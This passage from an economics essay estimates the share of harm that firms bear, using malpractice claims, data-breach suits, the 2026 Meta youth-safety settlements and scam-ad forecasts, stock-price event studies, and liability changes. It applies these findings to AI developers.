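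Of people whose condition involved a product, 59% blamed someone else, as did 53% of those whose condition was work-related. Across products, work, medical treatment and motor accidents, between 46% and 80% of those who blamed someone sought compensation. These rates are far higher than the claim rates of 1.5% and 2.5% in the hospital studies, partly because seeking compensation includes steps short of a formal claim. They also cover only people who already blamed someone, while the doctors who read hospital records counted errors that patients may never have known about. Many victims probably never consider compensation.

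Others drop out when they look for a lawyer. Jotwell reports that lawyers turned away 53% of the people who approached them, more than double the rate thirty years earlier, usually because a case would cost too much relative to what it was likely to recover.

Many people don't claim compensation even when they don't have to prove fault. Workers' compensation pays for injuries on the job whoever was to blame, but only 29% of people who were hurt or fell ill at work applied for it. Those who didn't apply most often said that it wasn't anyone's fault. Some of them may have had only a cold, which the scheme wouldn't normally cover. Still, a strict liability rule for AI would have the same problem if victims didn't know they could claim without proving carelessness.

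### Lawsuits after data breaches

Data breaches resemble many AI harms more closely than surgical injuries do. One failure at a technology company can affect millions of people, most of whom lose little. Someone whose bank account is emptied a year later may not know which leak led to the theft.

Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti (2014) found that the odds of a lawsuit after a data breach were 3.5 times greater when people had suffered financial harm, and six times lower when the company offered them free credit monitoring. A 5% chance of a lawsuit would rise to about 16% with financial harm, or fall to just under 1% with free monitoring. Companies that offer monitoring may differ in other ways, so the offer may not explain the whole difference. If it does have a large effect, a company can reduce what it expects to pay by far more than it reduces the harm.

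Defendants settled 30% more often when the plaintiffs alleged a financial loss or when a court had certified a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of many people. Class actions make the claim rate hard to interpret. If a million people each have too little at stake to hire a lawyer, a single class action can raise the number with a claim from none to a million, but each person may recover only a tiny amount.

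Lawsuits over data have become much more common. *DMCAR Trend #6*, by the law firm Duane Morris, counts 109 class actions in 2018, 604 in 2022 and 1,822 in 2025. Another law firm, BakerHostetler, found class actions in 14% of security breaches in its latest annual review, up from 9% a year earlier, according to Digitalisation World's *BakerHostetler's 12th annual Data Security Incident Report highlights cyber challenges in 2025*. The review covers more than 1,250 incidents from the firm's own practice, and companies that hire a large law firm after a breach may be more likely than most to be sued.

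These figures count lawsuits and settlements. They don't compare the money paid with the victims' losses, and they leave out any fall in the company's share price, so none of them is an estimate of φ.

### Dividing payments by damage

The obvious way to calculate φ for a single large accident is to divide what the company paid by an estimate of the damage. The result can depend almost entirely on that estimate. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes two estimates of the yearly cost of medical injury, one of $17 billion and one of about $950 billion. The larger figure includes the economic cost of lost lives and covers unpreventable injuries. If healthcare providers paid $5 billion a year, φ would be 29% on the first estimate and 0.5% on the second.

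The numerator and denominator have to cover the same harm. If the $5 billion included compensation for deaths but the $17 billion left those deaths out, the denominator would be too small.

Well-known disasters are also unrepresentative. When the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, the source of the oil was obvious, and BP was rich enough to pay large claims. The ratio of payments to harm in that spill would be a poor guide to pollution that nobody traces to a company. It would also leave out companies that took similar risks but had no accident, and their conduct matters just as much for safety.

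Contracts can keep a company's share of the harm small even when the cause is obvious. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. Its customers knew within hours whose software had failed, but their contracts limited what the company owed them.

### How far the record applies to AI

An AI company may have a log of the conversation or the agent's actions, much as a hospital has a patient's chart. But very few of the New York patients filed claims, even though they had charts. A record helps only if someone who can recognize the error reads it. A user who follows bad medical advice from a chatbot can reread the conversation, but third parties have no access to the log, so their claim rate could be even lower than the patients'.

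The size of each loss matters as much as the evidence. Defending a malpractice claim cost $52,521 on average in Studdert and colleagues' sample, and claimants must also pay their own lawyers and experts. A person who loses $2,000 to an AI-written scam can't sensibly bring a case that expensive. Joining other victims in a class action works best when the same failure hurt everyone in the same way, as in a leak of stored conversations. Wrong answers given to thousands of people about different illnesses would be more like malpractice, because each case would need separate experts.

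A business that buys access to a model may agree to a limit on damages, as CrowdStrike's customers did, though a large buyer may be able to negotiate a higher limit. A pedestrian hit by a robot that runs on the model hasn't agreed to any such limit, and so can have stronger legal rights than the customer, but may find it harder to discover whom to sue.

Part of the hospitals' 12% share was the cost of extra days of care for patients they injured. AI developers don't treat the people they injure, so they won't absorb that cost. Without it, the hospitals' share was 6%. Developers that charge by usage may earn a little from minor failures, since a customer whose agent fails at a task may pay to run it again.

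Malpractice is also an old kind of lawsuit, with specialist lawyers and insurers. According to Jotwell, injured people are more likely to claim where such lawsuits are well established. The rate of claims against AI developers may therefore start low and rise as lawyers learn which cases pay, as it did for class actions over data after 2018.

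## Settlements and penalties for harm on social media platforms

Social media companies resemble AI developers more closely than hospitals do, and lawyers have only recently learned how to win cases against them. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, says 3.6 billion people use its platforms each day (OPB, *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off*, 2026). Some users harm others through bullying, fraud or sexual exploitation, much as some people misuse chatbots. It is also hard to prove that a particular platform caused a harm. A depressed teenager who spends hours on Instagram may have been depressed before using it, and probably uses TikTok too.

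### The shield of Section 230

American platforms have also had unusual legal protection. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material that someone else provided. If one user posts a fake investment scheme and another loses money on it, the victim can sue the fraudster but generally not the platform. In such cases the platform pays almost nothing in damages, however many victims make claims.

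Plaintiffs have gotten around this by suing over the design of the platforms. KQED's *Meta Faces Up to $1.4 Trillion Reckoning as Youth-Addiction Trial Opens* dates their success with this strategy to the last two years. They blame features the company built itself, such as infinite scroll, instead of the posts users see. State attorneys general, who bring cases on behalf of the public, also say that Meta misled people about the risks.

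In June 2026 a Los Angeles judge ruled that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment bars claims about addictive design, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge upholds $6M social media addiction verdict against Meta, YouTube* (2026). A New Mexico judge also rejected the Section 230 defence, the New Mexico Department of Justice reports. Higher courts may disagree. Even if the rulings stand, they do little for someone defrauded by another user's post, so a platform could bear a much larger share of the harm from compulsive use than from fraud.

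### The Meta settlement

On August 26, 2026, about a week after a trial opened in Oakland, California, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories. The states alleged that Meta had designed its platforms to hook children and had hidden the harm. Texas made a separate deal for more than $1 billion, bringing the total to roughly $18 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the main agreement required the court's approval.

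*Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the states are guaranteed $12.1 billion. Meta will pay over ten years, as *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports. If Meta pays in equal instalments at the end of each year, the guaranteed money is worth about $8.1 billion on the day of the deal, at a discount rate of 8%. The last payment will arrive about fifteen years after the attorneys general began investigating in 2021.

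Ortutay and Chan report that the remaining $5 billion or so depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar limits and paying the same amount between them. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) also lists Snap. If the rivals accept, Meta's own limits also get stricter. The Georgia Attorney General's *Carr Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History* (2026) gives the details of the time limits.

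| | Meta alone | If its rivals join |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to the states | $12.1 billion | Up to $17.1 billion |
| Children's daily time limit | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram, for five years | One hour on each platform, for ten years |
| Night-time block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | Longer |

Meta must also interrupt children with a pause after 15 minutes of continuous use, and stop push notifications during school hours. It will hide "like" counts from teenagers by default and remove some filters that imitate cosmetic procedures. Within a year it must be able to tell children, teenagers and adults apart. An independent auditor will have access to internal data, though Meta doesn't have to follow its recommendations. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, told Bansal and Hendrix that the agreement leaves some harmful features unchanged, including infinite scroll.

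Part of the deal depends on what Meta's rivals do, which addresses the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues describe among AI developers. If Meta alone limits teenagers to an hour, they can spend the rest of the evening on TikTok. Meta then loses advertising revenue, and some of the harm moves to another app. Meta publicly urged its rivals to adopt the same measures, even though it would owe about $5 billion more if they did.

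### Why the payment doesn't measure the harm

The full $17.1 billion is 8.5% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion and about 29% of its 2025 profit, which Fortune (2026) puts at about $60 billion. It is also about 9% of what the states had been seeking, which their lawyer told the court was closer to $193 billion than to the $1.4 trillion Meta had cited, according to AFP's *US states seek $200bn penalty in blockbuster Meta lawsuit* (2026). The 9% overstates the share, because the trial covered claims by at most 29 states and the settlement covers 47. Inability to pay doesn't explain the gap, since Meta was worth about $1.5 trillion.

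None of these ratios is an estimate of φ, because none has the harm as its denominator. *The Meta social media trial* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Meta's lawyers reached $1.4 trillion by applying the maximum fine of $20,000 to every alleged violation, which implies 70 million violations. The states based their count of violations on the estimated number of young people affected, according to a Reuters story in Carrier Management (2026). Such a formula can add the same amount to the penalty for a teenager who lost a little sleep as for one who was hospitalized.

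Asked what Meta should pay, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, mentioned its annual revenue of $200 billion and said that "maybe that amount would be appropriate", or more, or less. Meta's counterproposal was $4 million, KQED reports, and the judge was sceptical of both sides' figures. The highest figure in the case was 350,000 times the lowest, and there was no agreed estimate of the injury to narrow the range.

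A settlement also reflects what each side expects to happen in court. If the states had a 9% chance of winning $193 billion, their case was worth about $17 billion, the same as a 50% chance of winning $34 billion. Either side might also accept a worse sum to avoid years of appeals, and the states might take less money in return for stricter limits on the product.

The settlement covers a different set of harms from the one that an estimate of φ would need:

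- It resolves the states' claims over Meta's sharing of Facebook users' data with firms such as Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, so part of the money pays for something other than harm to children.
- It leaves open the claims of individuals and school districts, so Meta may pay more for the same injuries.
- It leaves out Meta's legal costs and the advertising revenue that Meta will lose when children spend less time on its apps.

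Meta reported $2.4 billion of legal expenses in a single quarter of 2026, according to Fortune, though such a figure can include money set aside for future settlements. The money from the states' deal can go to after-school programmes and mental health services, so a young adult whom Instagram harmed at 14 may get nothing from it.

### What courts have ordered Meta to pay

New Mexico, which is not part of the settlement, took its own case to trial. It asked a jury for more than $2 billion. Fortune reports that this was the maximum fine of $5,000 on each of two counts for 208,700 users under 18. The jury found 75,000 violations and fined Meta $375 million. In August a judge added $567 million for remedies, including $420 million for treatment, according to NPR's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*. The total is $942 million, and Meta has said it will appeal, PBS reports.

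The closest thing to a published estimate of the harm comes from this case. The state proposed a $3.7 billion remedy, including more than $2.8 billion for mental health treatment over 15 years, according to Barchart. If the harm equaled that amount, Meta's $942 million would cover about 25% of it. But the $3.7 billion is the cost of future services, and would be a poor measure of what young people had already suffered. Meta also challenged the state's method, and the judge found that Meta was "not alone" in causing the problem, according to Gizmodo's *Meta Officially Ruled a 'Public Nuisance'*. Meta's share would be about 50% if it caused half of a $3.7 billion harm, but 2.5% if the harm it caused was ten times the cost of the plan.

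The New Mexico orders come to about $440 per resident of the state. The multistate settlement guarantees about $42 per resident and would pay at most about $60. Instagram presumably harms children in New Mexico about as much as it harms children in Arizona, so Meta could bear at least seven times as large a share of very similar harm in New Mexico as in Arizona. Some of the difference may disappear on appeal, and the New Mexico case also covered Meta's concealment of child sexual exploitation on its platforms.

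K.G.M., a young woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child, was the first individual plaintiff whose case reached a jury. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in 2026. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to Fortune. Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reports that the judge denied a new trial in June. Both companies appealed in July.

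If that verdict stands, the companies will pay twice what the jury thought K.G.M.'s injuries were worth. They could still end up paying for only a tiny share of the harm to all young users, because most of those harmed may never sue.

Other cases have ended in smaller payments or none from Meta. A Kentucky school district settled with four companies for $27 million, including $9 million from Meta, according to JURIST's *Meta says state AGs seek $1.4T over youth safety claims* (2026). In August a teenage plaintiff settled with YouTube, Snap and TikTok and dropped the case against Meta. Meta said the evidence showed that the plaintiff had spent only minutes a day on its platforms and had opened most of the accounts after hiring a lawyer. CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial* reports that thousands of lawsuits remain and that jury selection for another trial, against Meta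 and Snap, began in October 2026.

### What Meta expected to pay for scam advertising

Before courts or regulators act, companies rarely publish what they expect to pay for harm. In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal Meta documents that contained forecasts of both revenue from scam advertising and the penalties for it.

Late in 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. One document put revenue from the advertisements with the clearest signs of fraud at about $7 billion a year. Another anticipated fines of up to $1 billion. A third stated that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam advertisements that carried higher legal risk, and that this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement.

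Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents gave a selective view of the company's approach. He called the 10% estimate rough and too broad because it included many legitimate advertisements, but he did not provide a corrected figure. The company said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% over 18 months.

A $1 billion fine is 14% of $7 billion in revenue, but the victims' losses are the right denominator. A fraudster who keeps buying advertisements presumably takes more from victims than the advertisements cost. The share therefore depends on how much of their takings fraudsters spend on advertising:

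| Part of the takings spent on Meta's advertisements | Victims' losses | $1 billion fine as a share of losses |
|---|---|---|
| One half | $14 billion | 7.1% |
| One third | $21 billion | 4.8% |
| One tenth | $70 billion | 1.4% |

The true share could be lower still, because $1 billion was the top of Meta's forecast and might have covered several years of advertisements. Counting Meta's other costs, such as private lawsuits and losing users or honest advertisers, would raise the share. So would excluding losses that the same fraudsters would have caused anyway, for instance by text message.

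The expected fine was also small compared with what Meta earned from the scams. Removing $7 billion of advertisements to avoid a $1 billion fine would leave the company $6 billion worse off, before counting any effect on its reputation. If victims lost $21 billion, Meta would have to bear a third of their losses to break even by removing the advertisements. An AI developer usually earns much less from each fraud. If someone pays $20 a month for a chatbot and uses it to steal $50,000, bearing even a small share of the victim's loss could make it worthwhile for the developer to close the account.

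### Section 230 and chatbots

AI developers have a weaker claim to protection under Section 230 than social media companies do. The law protects a service from liability for information that someone else provided, but a chatbot composes its own answers. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it doesn't cover generative AI. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected the defence in chatbot cases. Some of the early litigation centred on other arguments. When the mother of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the chatbot company Character.AI, the company's main defence was that its chatbot's words were protected speech.

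The defence is more plausible when an AI system passes on what someone else wrote. If an AI search tool quotes a defamatory web page word for word, it acts much like an ordinary search engine. If it summarizes the page and adds a false accusation, the developer will find it much harder to argue that the accusation came from somebody else.

A developer that loses Section 230 protection may still avoid paying damages. When a fraudster sends emails that a chatbot wrote, the developer may be unable to argue that the text is someone else's, but it can still argue that the fraudster chose the victim, told the lies and took the money.

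## Stock prices and the cost of a damaged reputation

Fines and settlements don't include the business a company loses when people stop trusting it. Economists estimate that loss from share prices. Investors pay for a company's future profits, so bad news should lower its market value by the fines and damages they expect it to pay, plus the profits they expect it to lose as customers and partners do less business with it.

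### How an event study works

Economists use event studies to estimate how news affects a company's stock market value. For example, an event study could estimate how the value of a $50 billion AI developer changes after newspapers report that its system has harmed people.

1. Predict how the shares would have moved without the news. Over the past year they moved 1.2% for every 1% move in the whole market. The market falls 1% in the three days around the report, so the shares should fall 1.2%.
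2. Compare the prediction with what happened. The shares fell 5.2%, or 4% more than predicted. On a $50 billion company, that 4% (the "abnormal return") is worth $2 billion.
3. Subtract the bills. If investors expect $200 million in fines, $300 million in damages and $100 million in repairs, $1.4 billion remains. This is the estimated reputational loss.

If the harm was $4 billion, the developer bore half of it, with 15 percent of the harm coming back to it through fines and damages and 35 percent through its damaged reputation. The $2 billion fall in its market value already includes the fines and damages, so adding them to it would count them twice.

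Share prices respond only to surprises. If investors had already seen a 20% chance of an incident, the earlier price would have reflected a fifth of its cost, and a $2 billion fall would mean a full cost of $2.5 billion. Shares also move for unrelated reasons, so researchers average over many companies. They then subtract the direct costs they can estimate and call the rest reputational loss. That remainder can include the expected cost of lawsuits that nobody has filed yet, or lost profits from a practice the company has to stop.

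### Harm to customers and investors

British regulators once made this kind of study unusually easy by keeping most investigations secret until the end, then announcing the misconduct and the penalty together. Private lawsuits rarely followed, so investors learned the full legal cost at once. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) started with 341 announcements from 2001 to 2011 and kept 40 that concerned listed companies and had no known leak or competing news.

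In 26 of these cases the victims were customers or investors, such as people who had bought unsuitable mortgage policies. The companies' shares fell 2.62% more than predicted, while fines and compensation came to 0.31% of the companies' value. The reputational loss was therefore 2.31%, about 7.5 times the payments. The paper's better-known figure of nine times covers all 40 cases and compares the loss with fines alone. Including compensation lowers it to about five. Lost profits from the banned practices don't seem to explain the reputational loss, because it was no larger where the misconduct had clearly been profitable.

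Companies that publish false accounts suffer a similar penalty. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) attributes about 67 cents of each dollar of lost value to damaged reputation, more than 7.5 times the legal penalty. About another 25 cents is lost because the price corrects after the false accounts had inflated it. A careful study has to subtract that amount too, because the company was never worth it.

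The evidence from cyberattacks is weaker. Kamiya, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*, collected 307 attacks on 224 American companies. They compared share prices after 118 attacks that exposed financial information, such as card numbers, with those after 47 that did not. Shares fell 1.09% over three days in the first group and 0.23% in the second. That difference could easily be due to chance, but over five days it grows to 1.25 percentage points and becomes marginally significant.

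Target, the American retailer, lost $890 million in market value on the day in 2013 when it disclosed a breach affecting 70 million customers. Subtracting $100 million for new computer systems and $292 million for legal and other costs leaves about $500 million.

Kamiya and colleagues also report that known costs explained only about 1% of the value lost in 75 attacks, which would make reputation very important. But they counted only attacks after which the company's shares fell. If the shares of 100 companies worth $10 billion each moved up or down 2% at random, about 50 would fall. Adding up only those would show a loss of about $10 billion, even though the average change across all 100 would be about zero. The calculation also treats 54 attacks with no cost data as having cost nothing.

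### The dispute over product recalls

In an influential 1985 study, Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman examined 32 recalls of drugs and medical devices between 1974 and 1982. They found that the manufacturers' shares fell by an average of 6.1% over two weeks. This loss was about twelve times the direct cost of the recalls. After someone poisoned Tylenol capsules in 1982, Johnson & Johnson lost more than $1 billion of its market value, about ten times what it spent on the recall, new packaging and advertising.

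Jarrell and Peltzman also reported large losses from car recalls, but that result has not held up. *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices* (Stephan, 2018) describes how George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly re-examined the recalls from 1975 to 1981. Car companies recalled vehicles so often that the days around one recall could include another. When Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly kept only the 29 recalls that didn't overlap, the average loss fell from 2.48% to a statistically insignificant 0.31%.

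Even in the original results, General Motors' shares fell more around its rivals' recalls than around its own, which suggests that other bad news for the industry was affecting its share price. Stephan's undergraduate thesis covers 201 large recalls from 1980 to 2016 and also finds no average effect. Drug recalls were much rarer, so overlap is less of a problem for that half of the 1985 study.

### Harm to strangers

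Pollution mostly harms people who have no dealings with the polluter. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that polluters' shares fell when news of their violations came out, but only by about as much as the legal penalties. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the sample covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with documented fines for 148. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) repeated the analysis and confirmed the result, and they again found no significant reputational loss in more recent data.

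The remaining 14 British cases concerned failures such as weak checks on money laundering. The companies paid fines averaging 0.19% of their value, but their shares rose slightly, though the rise could be due to chance. Armour and colleagues say earlier research on fraud, including a 1993 study by Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott, also found large reputational losses when the victims did business with the company and small, insignificant ones when they didn't.

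| Type of harm | Main victims | Cases | Estimated reputational loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug and device recalls | Customers | 32 | 5.6% of the company's value |
| British financial misconduct | Customers or investors | 26 | 2.31% |
| Cyberattacks exposing financial information | Customers | 118 | At most 1.09%, before subtracting costs |
| Car recalls without overlap | Customers | 29 | No significant loss |
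| British financial misconduct | Strangers | 14 | No significant loss |
| Environmental violations | Strangers | 478 | No significant loss |

In most of these comparisons, the type of company differs along with the type of victim. A chemical company might suffer less than a bank because its buyers care mainly about price, whoever the victims are. The British study avoids much of this problem by comparing similar companies under the same regulators, but 14 cases can't show that the loss is zero. A reputational loss of 1.5%, eight times the average fine, is also consistent with the results. The gap between the two groups shrinks from 2.8 to 1.5 percentage points when Armour and colleagues allow for differences such as company size and the 2007 financial crisis, though it remains significant.

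The pollution studies greatly strengthen the case for a small loss because they cover far more events and two separate periods. The evidence on customer harm is less consistent. Armour and colleagues cite a large study of corporate lawsuits that found smaller reputational losses than earlier work had, perhaps because it included less serious cases. Harm to customers sometimes costs a company much more than its legal bills, but there is no reliable ratio between the two.

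### What this means for AI misuse

If AI developers resemble polluters and banks, they will bear little of the harm that misuse does to strangers beyond what courts and regulators make them pay. If those payments cover 3% of the harm, φ will be about 3%. In a column for the economics website VoxEU, Armour and colleagues conclude that penalties should be much larger for harm to third parties than for harm to customers, because the market adds so little to the penalty when third parties are harmed.

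Misuse could still alarm an AI developer's customers in a way that money laundering doesn't alarm a bank's. A company that uses the same model to answer its own customers' questions might take a serious misuse case as a sign that the developer tests its products badly. It might also fear that regulators will restrict the model. The financial and pollution studies can't show how often business customers would react this way.

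### The size of the scandal and the size of the harm

Multiplying an AI developer's legal bills by 7.5 would not reliably estimate its total loss from harm to customers, because Armour and colleagues found no link between the size of a company's payments and the size of its reputational loss. Jarrell and Peltzman found that a drug company could expect to lose more than 3% of its value even from a recall that cost almost nothing and got no coverage in *The Wall Street Journal*.

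The cost of a scandal to a developer may therefore be closer to a fixed amount, whatever the size of the harm. If a developer worth $100 billion loses 2.31% of its value, the damage to its reputation costs it $2.31 billion. That is more than four times the harm if customers lost $500 million, but less than 5% of the harm if they lost $50 billion. The developer would save the full $2.31 billion by preventing the incident, but might save nothing by halving the harm.

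A company that fears bad publicity will lower its share price has a reason to conceal incidents as well as to prevent them. Among drug recalls in which the product stayed on the market, the company's shares fell 6.4% when *The Wall Street Journal* covered the recall and 3.8% when it didn't. Some of that difference may be because the newspaper covered more serious recalls.

Event studies cover only the incidents that became public. In the British cases where the victims were customers or investors, compensation averaged 0.18% of a company's value, and the company's total loss averaged 2.62%. If the compensation matched the victims' losses, the companies lost almost fifteen times as much as their victims. But if regulators caught only one such case in fifteen, a company deciding how to behave would expect to lose about as much as its victims.

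Shareholders bear these losses, but managers decide how careful to be. Kamiya and colleagues found that after cyberattacks exposing financial information, the share of chief executives' pay that came from bonuses fell by about five percentage points, but their total pay didn't change significantly. A chief executive may therefore lose little even when the company bears a large share of the harm (φ).

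### When investors misjudge

Investors have to guess what an incident will cost, and they can be badly wrong. A.H. Robins stopped selling the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, in the United States in 1974 after doctors linked it to severe infections. The company's shares lost about $150 million in value. A decade later, Jarrell and Peltzman estimated that lawsuits and the withdrawal would cost Robins less than a third of that, so most of the fall looked like a reputational loss. But investors had underestimated the legal bill. More than 327,000 lawsuits and claims eventually followed, and the company filed for bankruptcy.

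Investors might also overreact. An economist at the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, suspected this when discussing the drug results, because lost sales and lawsuits didn't seem large enough to explain the falls in stock prices. The economist also pointed out that a large fall doesn't prove that φ is large. Investors may expect a company to pay heavy damages because it did a great deal of harm, in which case the company's loss and the total harm are both large.

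If customers move to a rival, the developer's loss still counts towards φ, but society loses less because the rival gains. In practice, rivals' shares have often fallen too, by 1.2% around drug recalls and by 0.37% around cyberattacks. Investors seem to have feared that the whole industry would suffer, so some of the loss may reflect expected regulation or weaker demand rather than distrust of one company.

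### Share prices and AI

Several 2026 studies link AI news to share prices, but they measure something other than what a harmful incident costs a developer:

- *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) uses 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 to test whether shares that are sensitive to news about AI risks earn different returns. Of four kinds of risk, only misinformation had a consistent effect. The paper links this to news about regulation, so it may reflect investors' views on policy more than the cost of false information.
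- *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares companies more and less sensitive to AI developments around the release of major models by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others.
- *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) follows 31 companies between June 2025 and March 2026 to see how investors react to news about what AI agents can do. The sharpest falls were among companies whose revenue AI threatened, whether or not anyone had misused it.

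*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matches 1,901 AI incidents with the reports that listed companies file about important events, and checks whether a company disclosed a consequence, such as a lawsuit or recall, or a measure it took in response. Researchers could use such incident records to choose dates for an event study, but they would need the day investors first heard the news, which may be well after the harm began.

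Even with accurate dates for incidents, their effect on the share prices of the largest companies would be hard to measure. An incident that costs a $2 trillion company $5 billion should lower its share price by 0.25%, a change that ordinary daily movements would easily hide. A privately held developer has no daily share price. Investors revalue it when it raises money, and by then months of other news have affected the price.

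### Do customers leave?

Sales figures can show directly whether customers leave. Reilly and Hoffer found that sales of a recalled American car line fell by about 5% in the month of the announcement, with no sign that the decline lasted. Jarrell and Peltzman calculated that this would cost a manufacturer less than $2 million in profit, yet they had estimated that market value fell by an average of about $140 million per recall. Either investors expected much larger losses, or, as the later study of non-overlapping recalls suggests, most of the fall in market value had another cause.

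Customers seem to have reacted more strongly to data breaches. Kamiya and colleagues found that, over three years, sales at companies that had lost financial information grew 3.2 percentage points less than sales at similar companies that hadn't been hacked. The estimate is only marginally significant, and most of the effect came from large companies and retailers. Retailers may have suffered more because shoppers can easily switch stores.

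A scandal can slow an AI product's growth even if its number of users keeps rising. If a chatbot with 100 million users normally grows 5% a month but grows only 3% in the month after a scandal, it ends the month with 2 million fewer users than it would have had, although the company can still announce record numbers. Comparing cancellations before and after the incident with those at rival services would measure the damage better than total users. The comparison should also separate individuals, who can switch chatbots in minutes, from businesses that have built a model into their software and would have to test a replacement.

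The reaction probably also depends on what customers already believed. In the published version of the cyberattack study, Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021) argue that a successful attack shouldn't damage a financially healthy company's reputation if everyone was fully informed about the risk beforehand. Most chatbot users know that chatbots sometimes make things up, so another invented court case may drive few of them away. A leak of their private conversations could drive away far more, because fewer of them expect it.

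## How firms behave when they bear more or less of the harm

Making a firm bear more of a harm improves safety only if it makes another precaution worth paying for. Raising the firm's share of the harm (φ) from 10% to 20%, for instance, gives it a reason to pay for precautions that prevent between $5 and $10 of harm per dollar spent. Doubling φ makes the product much safer if many such precautions are available, but no safer if there are none.

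Economists have studied laws and court rulings that suddenly made firms pay more or less for harm. These studies show whether firms acted differently, and by how much, but they don't measure φ before or after the change.

### Oil producers that had to post bonds

When an oil or gas well stops producing, its owner has to plug it so that it doesn't leak methane or contaminate groundwater. In Texas, small producers could avoid this expense by going bankrupt and leaving the state with an "orphan" well. A 2001 law made producers post a bond, which guarantees that someone else will pay for the damage if the producer can't. Insurers set the price of the bond based on the producer's finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

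Each producer had to have a bond when its annual licence came up for renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003. Producers couldn't choose their renewal month, so *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) could compare those that already had a bond with similar ones that didn't need one yet. The smallest 80% of producers cut their output by about 5% when the requirement began to apply to them. Among the smallest fifth, 28.3% left the industry that year, up from 16.5% the year before, while the rate among the largest fifth stayed at about 7%.

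Harm fell by much more than output:

| Measure of harm | All producers | Smallest 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Orphan wells left by departing producers, per lease | −65% | −76% |
| Violations of water protection rules, per lease | −25% | −33% |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas), per active drilling rig | −69% | No separate figure |

Part of the improvement came from better practices. The rest came about because producers with the worst records stopped drilling and larger, cleaner ones took over much of their business.

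The evidence on output is stronger than the evidence on harm. Boomhower estimates the effect on harm by comparing Texas before and after the law, so the results could also reflect anything else that made drilling safer at the time. The figures for violations and blowouts start from June 2001, nine months before anyone needed a bond. But the state's other new rules in those years were mostly procedural, and Boomhower finds that blowouts fell by 51% even relative to the trend in neighbouring Louisiana.

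The large fall in orphan wells makes sense if plugging a well costs much less than the harm it prevents. Boomhower roughly estimates that an orphan well does about $120,000 of harm, mostly by endangering groundwater, and that the state pays about $14,000 to plug one and clean up the site. On those figures, a producer that expected to bear even 12% of the harm would save money by plugging the well, but producers planning to go bankrupt presumably expected to bear almost none of it.

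Producers can also get rid of a well by selling it. Sarah Armitage, Boomhower and Catherine Hausman followed wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. Idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged five years later, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). The gap was about 9 points when a large company had sold the well to a small one. Some of these sales had a legitimate purpose, since small firms with low costs can keep a poor well going for longer. But a large company that sells its worst wells to a firm with no money also passes on a clean-up bill that the buyer may never pay.

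The summary gives typical plugging costs of $20,000 to $180,000, far above Boomhower's figure. At $20,000, a producer would need to bear about 17% of a $120,000 harm before plugging saved it money. At $180,000, it would save money by leaving the well unplugged even if it had to pay for all the harm.

### Parent companies with less to lose

A company can put a risky plant into a subsidiary, a separate company that it owns. If the pollution costs more to clean up than the subsidiary can pay, the parent normally owes nothing further. Before 1998, courts in some parts of the United States made an exception for toxic sites and made parents pay if they controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. The Supreme Court rejected this approach in *United States v. Bestfoods*. After that, a parent had to pay only if it had run the polluting plant itself or had abused the corporate form, for instance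 to commit fraud.

Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in regions where the ruling changed the law with plants elsewhere, including some owned by the same parent company. Over the next five years, the affected plants increased their ground pollution by 5–9% relative to the others. They also made 15–17% fewer changes to equipment and processes to reduce pollution, while their output stayed about the same. Plants with no parent company showed no increase in pollution, which suggests that the ruling was the cause.

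The ruling mattered only if a subsidiary couldn't pay, and only about 0.2% of plants went out of business in a typical year, so the parents' expected share of the harm probably fell very little. Their plants still polluted more. Akey and Appel found that the increase came mainly from subsidiaries in weak financial health, where the parent was most likely to benefit from the ruling. Investors seem to have valued the protection, because shares in the most affected parents did about 1% better than those of other parents around the court hearing, although they didn't move when the decision came out.

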